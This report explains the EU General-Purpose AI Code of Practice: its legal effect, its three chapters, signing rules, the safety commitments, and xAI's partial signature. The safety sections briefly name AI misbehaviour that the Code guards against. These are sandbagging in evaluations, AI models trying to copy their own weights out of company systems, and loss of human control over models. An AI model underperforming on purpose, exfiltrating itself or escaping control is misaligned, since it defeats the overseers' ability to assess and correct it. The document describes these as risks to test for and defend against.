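# Signing, partially signing or refusing the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

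## What is the Code of Practice, and what does signing it change in law?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other firms build into many products. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025 as a companion to the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the EU's binding law on artificial intelligence. A company that signs the Code commits to following it and can point to its adherence when the Commission asks whether it meets the Act. A company that does not sign has the same duties under the Act and must show another way that it meets them.

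Most of the leading developers, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, signed the whole Code. xAI, which develops the Grok models, signed one of the Code's three chapters. Meta, which owns Facebook and develops the Llama models, refused to sign. These choices do not change the companies' legal duties, but they affect what evidence of compliance each company can offer and how closely the Commission needs to question it.

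### The duties and the three chapters

The Act applies to the "provider" of a model, the company that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a company also places a model on the market when it builds the model into its own AI system and offers that system to others. There is an exception for some purely internal uses, but it does not cover the most advanced models.

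The European Commission's *Article 53*, in the wording in force since July 2026, sets out four main duties for every provider. The provider must keep technical documentation of the model, covering its training, testing and evaluation results, and give it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. It must give the firms that build on its model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own obligations. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes detecting and respecting rights holders' opt-outs from text and data mining. It must also publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training.

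A provider is exempt from the two documentation duties if it releases its model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), its architecture and information on its use. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary. The exemption does not apply if the model carries systemic risk.

The term "systemic risk" marks out the most advanced models. *Article 55*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines it as a risk specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities". The risk must have a significant effect on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many users or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through products that rely on the model. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities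 once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of computing effort.

Providers of these models must notify the Commission of them. According to RGPD's *Article 55*, they must also evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it fail or misbehave), assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, and track and report serious incidents. *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, adds a duty to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity.

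The Code's chapters follow this division closely, with one gap.

| Duty under the Act | Who carries it | Chapter of the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities, Article 53(1)(a) | All providers, except for open-source models without systemic risk | Transparency |
| Information for firms building on the model, Article 53(1)(b) | All providers, except for open-source models without systemic risk | Transparency |
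| Copyright policy, Article 53(1)(c) | All providers | Copyright |
| Public summary of training content, Article 53(1)(d) | All providers | None; the Commission's template applies |
| Model evaluation and adversarial testing, Article 55(1)(a) | Providers of models with systemic risk | Safety and Security |
| Assessment and mitigation of systemic risk, Article 55(1)(b) | Providers of models with systemic risk | Safety and Security |
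| Tracking and reporting of serious incidents, Article 55(1)(c) | Providers of models with systemic risk | Safety and Security |
| Cybersecurity, Article 55(1)(d) | Providers of models with systemic risk | Safety and Security |

The Act lists the level of detail of the training-content summary as a subject for a code of practice, but the AI Office wrote its own template for the summary and kept it separate from the Code. Every provider therefore has to complete the same template, whether or not it signs the Code.

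According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Transparency chapter has one commitment, centred on a standard Model Documentation Form covering details such as architecture, training data and energy use. The Copyright chapter also has one commitment, with measures on web crawling, infringing outputs and complaints from rights holders. The Safety and Security chapter is much the longest. It commits a company to writing a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how the company assesses and manages systemic risk across its models, and to sending the AI Office a Model Report on each model's risks and safeguards before its release. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes this chapter as relevant only to a small number of providers.

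### How the Code came about

Codes of practice entered the AI Act late. The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and neither the Parliament nor the Council suggested such codes in its own version. The idea appears to go back to November 2023, when the governments of France, Germany and Italy circulated an informal paper opposing "un-tested norms" for these models and proposing mandatory self-regulation instead. Negotiators added the codes in the final, closed-door talks between the EU institutions. Under the resulting compromise, the duties are binding but broadly worded, and a voluntary text supplies the detail.

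The AI Office called for participants on 30 July 2024, days before the Act entered into force. Its opening consultation drew 427 submissions, and nearly 1,000 people attended the first plenary at the end of September. Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code. The AI Office chose them as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups and did not pay them. Most came from computer science or AI governance research, though lawyers led the work on the copyright rules. A majority held posts at institutions outside the EU.

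They published three drafts, on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025, and took written and oral comments after each. The text grew from 36 pages to 66 between the first and second drafts, and the third draft put the transparency, copyright and safety rules into separate documents. The final version kept that separation, with different authors for each chapter, which made it easier for a company to sign one chapter without the others.

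Model developers had better access to the drafters than anyone else. They attended dedicated workshops with the chairs, whereas other participants met the chairs as a group only in four plenary sessions, where few got to speak (the chairs could also agree to private meetings). The Act provides some basis for this difference, since it lets providers "participate" in drawing up a code but lets others only "support" the process. Developers considering whether to sign in July 2025 had therefore been able to influence the text over several rounds, but they had not written it and had no veto over it. Unlike European standards bodies, which are supposed to work by consensus, the chairs could adopt rules over participants' objections, and they did so in some cases.

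The Act required a code by 2 May 2025. The chairs finished it more than two months late, three weeks before the duties began to apply on 2 August. On 1 August, the Commission and the AI Board, made up of member state representatives, published their adequacy assessments. Both bodies found that the Code's text covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. The assessments do not certify any company's conduct.

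### What adherence proves

The Act recognises three ways of showing compliance. The strongest is to follow a harmonised standard, a technical specification that the European standards bodies draw up at the Commission's request. A provider that complies with such a standard has a "presumption of conformity" for the duties the standard covers. The European Commission explains in its answers on standardisation that this presumption shifts the burden of proof to the authority, which has to disprove conformity.

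Following a code of practice has a weaker legal effect than following a harmonised standard. Under Article 53(4), providers "may rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published, but the paragraph gives them no presumption of conformity for doing so. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Article 55 repeats this last rule for models with systemic risk.

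Suppose the AI Office doubts that a company's copyright policy is good enough. If a harmonised standard existed and the company met it, the AI Office would have to show that the policy still fell short of the Act. Signing the Code gives less protection. A signatory can present its adherence as evidence, and the Commission has already accepted that the Copyright chapter covers the Act's duty on copyright policies, but the AI Office can still examine the facts and find a breach. A company that has not signed must first explain what it does and why that should count as adequate.

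According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, following the Code's copyright chapter does not guarantee compliance with copyright law itself, which national courts and the Court of Justice of the EU interpret. A signatory can satisfy the AI Office that it has a proper copyright policy and still lose a lawsuit brought by a publisher.

If the Code is a means of proof and creates no new duties under the Act, a signatory that misses a commitment has not infringed Article 53 or 55 for that reason alone. It can't rely on the Code as evidence on that point and needs to show compliance some other way. It is unclear how much this would help in practice, because a missed commitment is an obvious place for the AI Office to start asking questions.

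Recital 41 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the AI Act dated 8 July 2026, describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and notes that they "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A recital explains a law and is not binding by itself, but this one matches the binding text of Article 53(4) of the AI Act, which reserves the presumption for standards.

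The Omnibus also resolved a doubt about whether the Code had been properly approved. Article 53(4) refers to an "approved" code, but the original Article 56(6), reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, contained two procedures. In one, the AI Office and the Board assessed a code's adequacy and published the result. In the other, the Commission could approve a code through a binding implementing act and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The Commission used only the first procedure for the Code. Its July 2025 guidelines treated the adequacy assessment as sufficient, although its earlier answers to the public had pointed towards an implementing act.

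Under Recital 41, providers can rely on a code once it has a positive adequacy assessment. The new Article 56(6), as reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 56*, requires the Commission to assess the code, "taking utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and removes the power to grant a code general validity.

The Commission can no longer give the Code "general validity". This change made little difference to signatories, but it removed a real but remote risk for companies that had refused to sign. The Act never defined the term, and on one reading it would have made the Code the only accepted benchmark for every company, including those that hadn't signed. The Commission can still set common rules of its own, but only if no code was ready by 2 August 2025 or the existing one proves inadequate.

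Nobody can currently obtain the stronger form of proof, because harmonised standards for general-purpose models do not exist yet. The Act provides for them (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*) and treats codes as a stopgap until they arrive. In November 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* that the Commission was in no hurry to start work on the standards because it wanted to try out the Code first. This could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030.

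The Commission does not appear to have requested such a standard. The standards now in preparation concern high-risk AI systems, a separate category that the Act defines by how a system is used, not by how powerful its underlying model is. In July 2026 the Omnibus instructed the Commission to request more standards "without undue delay", but only for the high-risk requirements. Signing the Code therefore did not give Google a presumption of conformity that Meta missed by refusing.

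Signing simplifies a company's relationship with its supervisor. In its answers on the signing process, the European Commission promises to give signatories "increased trust" and to focus its enforcement on whether they follow the Code. Companies that do not sign have to report their own measures to the AI Office and can expect more requests for information. This is enforcement policy, and no rule in the Act shields a signatory from investigation.

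### How a company signs

To sign, a company completes a form and emails it to the AI Office. The person who signs must have the authority to bind the company, as a senior executive would. Companies that do not yet have a model on the market may also sign. There is no deadline, though the Commission asked existing providers to sign before 1 August 2025 so that it would know who intended to follow the Code when the duties took effect.

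The Commission's public list names 21 companies, with a separate note on xAI, but that figure is a poor guide to how many have accepted the safety commitments. Under Article 56(7), a provider whose models carry no systemic risk can limit its adherence to the Article 53 duties, which in practice means the Transparency and Copyright chapters. It still counts as a full signatory because it has signed everything relevant to it. Such a company may also sign the Safety and Security chapter, but the Commission then expects it to specify the models concerned. The list includes Google and Amazon as well as small European firms for which the Safety and Security chapter may never matter.

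Signatories did not have to implement every measure on the first day. The Commission acknowledged that some measures, such as those for cybersecurity, take time. It said the AI Office would treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith and would work with them, and would not necessarily consider their commitments broken. Signatories also meet in a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to keep the application of the Code consistent.

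A company may withdraw its signature at any time, and signing does not commit it to future versions of the Code. The AI Office is to review the text at least every two years, so the first review is due no later than the summer of 2027, and it will invite signatories to sign any updated version. Each revision will let every company decide again whether to sign.

### When the duties apply

A provider that leaves the Code must still comply with the Act, which has the same timetable for signatories and non-signatories. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* give three dates.

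The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and any model that reached the EU market after that day had to comply from the start. The Commission could not enforce them for the first year, but it expected providers to cooperate informally with the AI Office's technical staff and offered support to signatories in particular.

Enforcement became possible on 2 August 2026, and the European Commission announced its start the following day in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

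Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The same company can therefore have different deadlines for different models. A model it released in June 2025 still has months left to comply, while one it released that September has been subject to the full set of duties since launch. This affects how to interpret the early enforcement record, because the AI Office cannot yet hold the older models to the same standard.

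The Omnibus did not change these dates for developers of general-purpose models. It postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, on the grounds that the necessary standards and national authorities were not ready. Standards for general-purpose models were also missing, but the Code was already available to serve in their place.

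## What work does a full signature commit a company to?

Ten of the Code's twelve commitments concern safety and security, and these apply only to developers of models with systemic risk. They require a company to run a risk-management process that begins while a model is in development and continues for as long as the model is on the market. The other two commitments, one on transparency and one on copyright, mostly require a company to keep records, control web crawlers and answer requests.

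The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. Their statement appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, reproduces the text of the Code on its website.

### Records for regulators and customers

A signatory must have documented everything listed in the Code's Model Documentation Form by the time it places a model on the EU market. It can fill in the form or keep the same information in its own format. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the form covers the model's licence, version and release date, its architecture and size, its intended uses, and the software and hardware it depends on. The company must also record how it trained the model, where the data came from, how it curated the data, and how much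 computing power and energy it used.

Each item in the *Model Documentation Form* is marked to show whether it is meant for the AI Office, national authorities or "downstream providers", the firms that build AI systems on the model. Downstream providers should receive their part without having to ask. The AI Office has to request its part, state the legal basis and purpose, and limit the request to items it strictly needs. National authorities request their part through the AI Office, for example when checking a high-risk system that one company has built on another's model. Everyone who receives the information must protect trade secrets.

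The *Transparency Chapter*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute from the Code's text, adds some practical duties. A signatory must publish contact details for requests. If a downstream provider needs more information to understand the model or to meet its own obligations, the signatory must supply it within 14 days, unless circumstances are exceptional. The signatory must also update the documentation when the model changes and keep the old versions until ten years after the model's release. The Code encourages but does not require companies to publish parts of the documentation. A company that becomes a provider by modifying someone else's model has to document only its modification.

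Little of this goes beyond what the law already requires. The form follows Annexes XI and XII of the Act, which apply to every provider outside the open-source exemption, so a company that refuses the Code must still keep much the same information. Signing mainly adds a common layout and a deadline for answering customers.

### Crawling, opt-outs and complaints

The copyright commitment has five measures, which the Future of Life Institute also reproduces. Under the first, the company must write the copyright policy required by the Act as a single document covering every general-purpose model it places on the EU market, and must make particular people responsible for the policy. Publishing a summary of the policy is optional.

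A second measure restricts how the company's web crawlers collect training data. The crawlers may not bypass paywalls or other technical barriers to access. They must skip websites that courts or public authorities in the European Economic Area have recognised as persistently infringing copyright on a commercial scale. An EU website is to link to the official lists of these sites.

EU law allows text and data mining of works to which a company has lawful access, unless the rights holder has expressly reserved the right. Under the Code's measure on opt-outs, signatories commit to following robots.txt, a file in which a website's operator lists the pages that crawlers should not visit. This works well enough for a newspaper with its own website but badly for a musician whose songs appear on other companies' platforms, because the musician does not control those platforms' files.

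Rights holders and COMMUNIA (2025), an association that promotes the public domain, raised this problem during the drafting. COMMUNIA called for a full commitment to all standardised machine-readable opt-outs. The final text moved in that direction by requiring signatories to also respect other protocols, such as metadata attached to an individual file, if a European or international standards body has adopted them. A protocol without that status counts only if it is state of the art, rights holders use it widely, and discussions at EU level have produced general agreement on it. AI developers take part in those discussions, so a new protocol they oppose is unlikely to become binding quickly.

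Signatories must publish information about their crawlers and how these handle opt-outs, and offer rights holders automatic notice of changes. The Code encourages, but does not require, signatories that also run a search engine to ensure that opting out of AI training does not directly harm how a publisher appears in search results.

These rules cover crawlers that a company runs itself or has others run on its behalf. They require no equivalent checks on datasets that someone else has already collected. The chapter notes that copyright law still applies to such data, but the Code gives signatories little guidance on what to do before training on it.

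The remaining measures concern the model once it is in use. A signatory must take proportionate technical steps to stop the model from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way. It must also prohibit infringing uses in its terms or, if it releases the model under an open-source licence, warn users against them in the documentation. Finally, it must name a contact point for rights holders and act on their complaints within a reasonable time, unless they are plainly unfounded or repeat one it has already answered.

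The copyright chapter leaves much to the company's judgement. It sets no deadline in days and does not require the company to send any document to the AI Office automatically.

### Preparing a model for release

The safety commitments set deadlines for a signatory training a model that will cross the Act's computing threshold for systemic risk. The signatory must confirm its Safety and Security Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release. Confirming the Framework means obtaining whatever approvals the company's own governance rules require. The AI Office must have access to the unredacted Framework within five business days of confirmation.

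The Framework must explain how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable, which safeguards it will add as models become more dangerous, and who is responsible. It must also estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, released a sample framework based on the Code into the public domain in August 2025, so a company without a framework could copy it.

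With the Framework in place, the company has to identify the risks of this particular model. Four are compulsory:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, where a model helps someone carry out an attack or cause an accident
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyber offence, where a model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks
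- harmful manipulation, where a model helps to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers

The company must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must then write scenarios for how each risk could come about.

For each risk, the company gathers outside information, tests the model, works out the pathways to harm, and estimates the harm's probability and severity. The estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate". The testing rules are stricter and require evaluators to try to draw out the model's full abilities, at least as well as someone misusing it could, and to guard against "sandbagging", where a model deliberately underperforms. Evaluators also need enough time and access to a version with the fewest safeguards, where one exists. The Code gives 20 business days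 as a suitable minimum for most evaluations.

By default, qualified outside evaluators with no financial or management dependence on the company must test the model, in addition to the company's internal tests. One of the two exceptions applies if the company searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not appoint anyone suitable. The company must then treat the missing evaluation as an additional source of uncertainty.

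The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk, and must raise no materially different risk scenarios. The reference model can be one that went through the Code's full process, or one that was on the market before the Code was published, provided the company knows enough about it and has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. This exception spares a company from repeating the most expensive work for a smaller version of its main model, but it's of little use for a model that sets a new benchmark record.

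The company must then decide whether the risks are acceptable. For each of the four compulsory risks, it must define measurable "tiers", or levels of risk, based on what a model can do. At least one tier must lie above the model's current level. The company adds a safety margin to allow for mistakes in its tests, later improvements in the model, and safeguards that users might defeat. If it finds the risks unacceptable, it can't proceed until it has reduced them and repeated the assessment. This rule applies to further development and use, including inside the company, as well as to release.

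Possible safeguards include filtering training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use and limiting access to vetted users. The safeguards the company chooses must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them.

A separate commitment covers theft and unauthorised access. The company must state which attackers it intends to withstand. These must include hostile insiders and a skilled non-state group, which the Code describes as roughly ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. Insiders can include AI models that try to copy their own weights out of the company's systems. The list does not name state hackers, but the company must add any other attackers it expects.

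The Code lists security measures, such as encrypting the weights, keeping a register of every copy and checking the backgrounds of staff with access. It lets a company substitute others that achieve the same objectives, and introduce the measures in stages as the model becomes more capable. This is separate from the AI Office's general allowance for signatories that needed time to implement their commitments. The security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

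### The Model Report

The company brings this work together in a Model Report, which must reach the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. In it the company has to justify in detail why it considers the risks acceptable, and state the conditions under which that reasoning would fail. It also has to supply:

- the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each
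- a description of the safeguards and their limitations
- any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers
- the model's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user's first message) and the principles it is meant to follow
- an outline of how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months

The company may redact the report only where national security law requires it. The company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith, but it must send an interim version with its main justification without delay. The chapter does not require the company to wait for the AI Office to read or approve the report before release.

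Signatories publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove commercially sensitive material.

| Document | Who receives it | When | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model documentation | Downstream providers; the AI Office and national authorities on request | Ready at release | Encouraged |
| Copyright policy | No automatic recipient | Kept up to date | Summary encouraged |
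| Information on crawlers and opt-outs | Rights holders and the public | Kept up to date | Required |
| Safety and Security Framework | AI Office, unredacted | Within 5 business days of confirmation | Summary if necessary for managing systemic risk |
| Model Report | AI Office, unredacted except for national security | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | Summary if necessary for managing systemic risk |
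| Serious incident reports | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Initial report within 2 to 15 days | No commitment |

### After release

The company must monitor the model once people are using it, for instance through user feedback, bug bounties and records of misuse. It must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards, and any chain of thought, which is the intermediate reasoning the model writes out before answering. It can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules for responsible testing, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

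The company must update its Model Report if something undermines the reasons for considering the model safe. If the cause is a deliberate change, such as giving the model new tools, the company must finish the update and a new risk assessment before it releases the change. For its most capable models, it must send an update at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one is due within a month, or the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. The company must also review the Framework at least once a year and record any failure to follow it.

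Serious incidents have the tightest deadlines. The time limit starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start it.

| What the model directly or indirectly led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
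| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company then reports at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and files a final report within 60 days of doing so. It must keep the records for at least five years. Under the chapter, reporting an incident is not an admission of fault.

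Meeting these deadlines takes considerable preparation. A company that learns on Monday that its model helped shut down a power grid has until Wednesday to describe the chain of events, the harm and its response. It can omit facts it does not yet know, but it needs people who can recognise a reportable incident and retrieve the relevant logs.

### Who is responsible inside the company

Under Commitment 8, a company agrees to divide up responsibility for systemic risk (Measure 8.1), give the people responsible enough resources (8.2), and promote a healthy "risk culture" (8.3). Measure 8.1 distinguishes four responsibilities and gives examples of who might hold them.

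| Responsibility | The work | Who would hold it in a large company | Simpler arrangement for smaller companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company manages systemic risk | A risk or audit committee of the board, or another suitable independent body | One member of the supervisory board |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or head of product, and the managers below them | None specified |
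| Support and monitoring | Helping and checking the risk owners, including by conducting risk assessments | An executive with no responsibility for research or products, such as a chief risk officer | At least one person in executive management |
| Assurance | Advising the board on whether the whole process is adequate | A chief audit executive or head of internal audit, with outside reviewers where appropriate | The board makes its own periodic assessment |

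Having different people own and monitor risks matters most when a release is close, because a head of product who owns a new model's risks also wants to launch it. Under the Code, a chief risk officer who is not responsible for the launch also assesses those risks, a board committee supervises both executives, and internal audit checks whether they followed the company's process. If both executives report to the same chief executive, the monitoring is not fully independent of commercial pressure, so the board committee and the auditors matter more.

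A company that adopts all the arrangements in the table, as appropriate to its risks, is presumed to have fulfilled Measure 8.1. This presumption covers only that measure and is separate from the Act's presumption of conformity. A company may divide the responsibilities differently to suit its structure, but then it has to be ready to explain why its arrangement works.

How much freedom this leaves is a matter of interpretation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, which the EU Publications Office issued on 28 October 2026, addresses this question. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, on the grounds that clarification is most needed there, and interprets the measure through its wording, legal context and purpose. It also applies the EU law principles of proportionality and *effet utile*, which means that a rule should have practical effect.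 An arrangement that exists only on an organisation chart would be hard to defend under *effet utile*.

The report interprets the Code but does not amend it. It relates the measures to established practice in other safety-critical industries and suggests priorities for companies, with a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. Signatories had by then been subject to the Act's duties for more than a year, so some may have to revise structures they had already set up.

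Measure 8.2 covers staff, money, computing power, and access to information. The company's management bodies must oversee how it allocates these resources. Even a well-staffed safety team can't test a model properly if the research division has taken all the available chips.

Risk culture is harder to verify, and the Code gives indicators of a healthy one rather than separate obligations. In a healthy culture, leaders explain the Framework to staff, employees can challenge decisions, and anonymous surveys show that they feel able to raise concerns. The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and does not punish those who report systemic risks to the authorities, although EU law also protects whistleblowers.

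Outside assessors look for similar structures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies' safety frameworks partly on whether they provide for an executive risk officer, an internal audit function and a board committee on risk.

### What signatories have produced

Two leading signatories, Anthropic and OpenAI, already had safety policies in force when the Code was published. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares the Code's measures with companies' own policies, including version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, and the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025. Both companies have since published a separate document for regulators and kept the older policy alongside it.

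OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026, more than ten months after the Code appeared. The document is the public summary of the company's Safety and Security Framework under the Code, and also its compliance document for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. OpenAI said that its Preparedness Framework was still "the foundation" and that the new document applied relevant parts of it to specific legal obligations. The summary's publication date does not show when the AI Office received the full version.

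Two months later, just before enforcement began, OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) described how the company's practices fit the EU rules. Many of the practices it lists are older than the Code, including testing before release, "system cards" that report the results, outside testers, and a public description of how OpenAI's models should behave. OpenAI says the Frontier Governance Framework explains how these practices align with the Code. The document does not mention copyright, although OpenAI also signed the Code's copyright chapter.

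Anthropic has made a similar division. It says its December 2025 Frontier Compliance Framework is for California's law and "other regulatory requirements", while its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, remains voluntary. Earlier, when Anthropic announced that it would sign the Code, it said that the frameworks the Code requires build upon that policy.

The new documents do add to the companies' existing policies, though. Anthropic's voluntary policy currently sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Its compliance framework also covers cyber offence, radiological and nuclear threats, and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's framework makes the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the legal provider of its most advanced models in the EU, responsible for overseeing systemic risk. It also provides for yearly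 reviews, with a plan to correct any failure to follow the Code.

Companies used to choose what to publish about a model's risks and when. Probably the largest change under the Code is that signatories give a regulator the full Framework and Model Report, including test results and reasoning that a system card can leave out, and submit incident reports on a fixed schedule. By contrast, some of the copyright work was already routine. Anthropic states that its crawler identifies itself openly and respects robots.txt, which covers part of the measure on opt-outs.

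It is hard to tell how much of the new work the Code caused, because both companies wrote documents that also serve California's law and might have written similar ones without signing the Code. The clearest evidence of a separate effect is the provisions that refer to the Code, such as OpenAI's Irish oversight and its rules for updating Model Reports.

OpenAI's document also departs from the Code's wording in places. The Code requires measurable tiers for all four compulsory risks. OpenAI has three tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing before it. That could be right about safety, but the Code allows alternatives to tiers only for risks outside the compulsory four.

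The Code makes independent external testing the default, whereas OpenAI writes in its public summary that it "may" seek input from external experts. The summary may be less specific than the version the AI Office holds, and its wording does not establish what OpenAI does in practice. The same caution applies to Commitment 8, where OpenAI assigns oversight to the Irish board but does not say who holds the other three responsibilities. It refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more on how it governs deployment.

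### The Signatory Taskforce

Several companies will face the same questions, such as whether monitoring can replace testing before release. Signatories can discuss these questions with the AI Office in the Signatory Taskforce, which first met on 30 January 2026. The European Commission has published the taskforce's rules of procedure in a document called the Vademecum.

The Signatory Taskforce discussed the safety and copyright chapters at its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. The AI Office discussed how information about how people actually use models could support risk assessment and complement tests before release. Signatories also considered what they should disclose about their crawlers and their handling of opt-outs, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks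 and copyright transparency*.

On both subjects, the Code states an aim and leaves the method open. The meetings give signatories a chance to learn what the AI Office expects before they have to defend their choices in a formal inquiry. The discussions can also shape how the AI Office understands the Code's vaguer terms, so companies have a reason to attend despite the staff time involved.

### Who decides what is safe enough

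One objection to the safety chapter is that companies still set their own standard. The Code lists the risks they must examine but does not set the level of risk at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. Each company defines its own risk tiers, chooses its safety margin and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI, for example, says it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by making a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence. Two companies could test equally capable models, reach opposite conclusions and both say they had followed the Code.

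Companies also influence the standard used to judge them. The Code defines "best practice" as what providers of these models accept as the best way to manage risk. It often requires the "state of the art", which goes further, but the same companies do much of the research at that level.

However, the Code limits this discretion at several points. A company can't leave out any of the four compulsory risks or define its tiers so vaguely that no test could show whether a model had reached them. It must also explain in writing why its criteria keep the risk acceptable. The AI Office sees the full explanation and competitors' equivalent documents, so an unusually lenient threshold should stand out. Outside evaluators provide a further check, and the AI Office can still find that the company has breached the Act.

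Another, practical reason for leaving the criteria open was that the science of measuring these risks is immature. The chapter calls the search for effective methods an "evolving challenge". A fixed test score written into the Code in July 2025 would probably have been out of date within months, and companies would have had an incentive to train their models specifically to satisfy it.

This reply answers the charge that the Code lets companies do as they like, but it does not give a common definition of "safe". It also relies heavily on the AI Office's ability to read long technical reports critically and challenge the companies that wrote them. On the day the chapter was published, the experts who drafted it called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and warned that the office had too few staff and nobody whose job was to follow developments at the frontier.

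## Why did xAI sign only the Safety and Security chapter, and what does that leave open?

xAI announced its choice on 31 July 2025, two days before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. In a post on X, the company wrote that it "supports AI safety" and would sign the Safety and Security chapter. It called requirements in the other parts "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an over-reach. Shah (2025), in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, reported the statement for Reuters, which got no immediate answer when it asked whether xAI would sign the other two chapters as well.

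In its statement, xAI did not identify any copyright measure that went too far, or make any specific complaint about the Transparency chapter, whose form mostly repeats what the Act requires of every provider. A lawsuit in the United States gives some indication of what xAI dislikes. On 18 November 2026, xAI asked a federal appeals court to overturn a judge's refusal to temporarily block a Californian law that requires public summaries of training data, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). If xAI was also worried about disclosure in Europe, refusing the copyright chapter did little to help, because the EU requires every provider to publish a training summary whether or not it signs.

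xAI's support for safety fits Elon Musk's long-standing warnings about dangerous AI, but the company's practice at the time did not match it. Two weeks before the announcement, Nolan (2025) pointed out in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* that xAI had launched its newest model without a system card.

### Can a company sign only one chapter?

The Act does not clearly provide for signing only the Safety and Security chapter. Article 56(7) lets providers of models without systemic risk leave that chapter out, but xAI signed it and left out the two chapters meant for all providers of general-purpose models.

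A strict reader could conclude that the one kind of partial signature described in Article 56(7) is the only kind allowed. The paragraph otherwise refers to joining "the full code", which suggests that a developer of advanced models must sign all of it or none. On that reading, xAI's signature might not be evidence of compliance at all, even on safety. The Code's own documents give this reading some support, since each chapter refers to "this Code" in the singular and the signature form commits a company to the Code as a whole.

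The European Commission states in its guidance that a provider that opts out of a chapter loses the Code's help in demonstrating compliance "in that respect", which implies that the provider keeps this help for the chapters it signs. The Commission applied this rule to xAI in its list of signatories, noting that xAI signed the Safety and Security chapter and must show compliance on transparency and copyright through "alternative adequate means".

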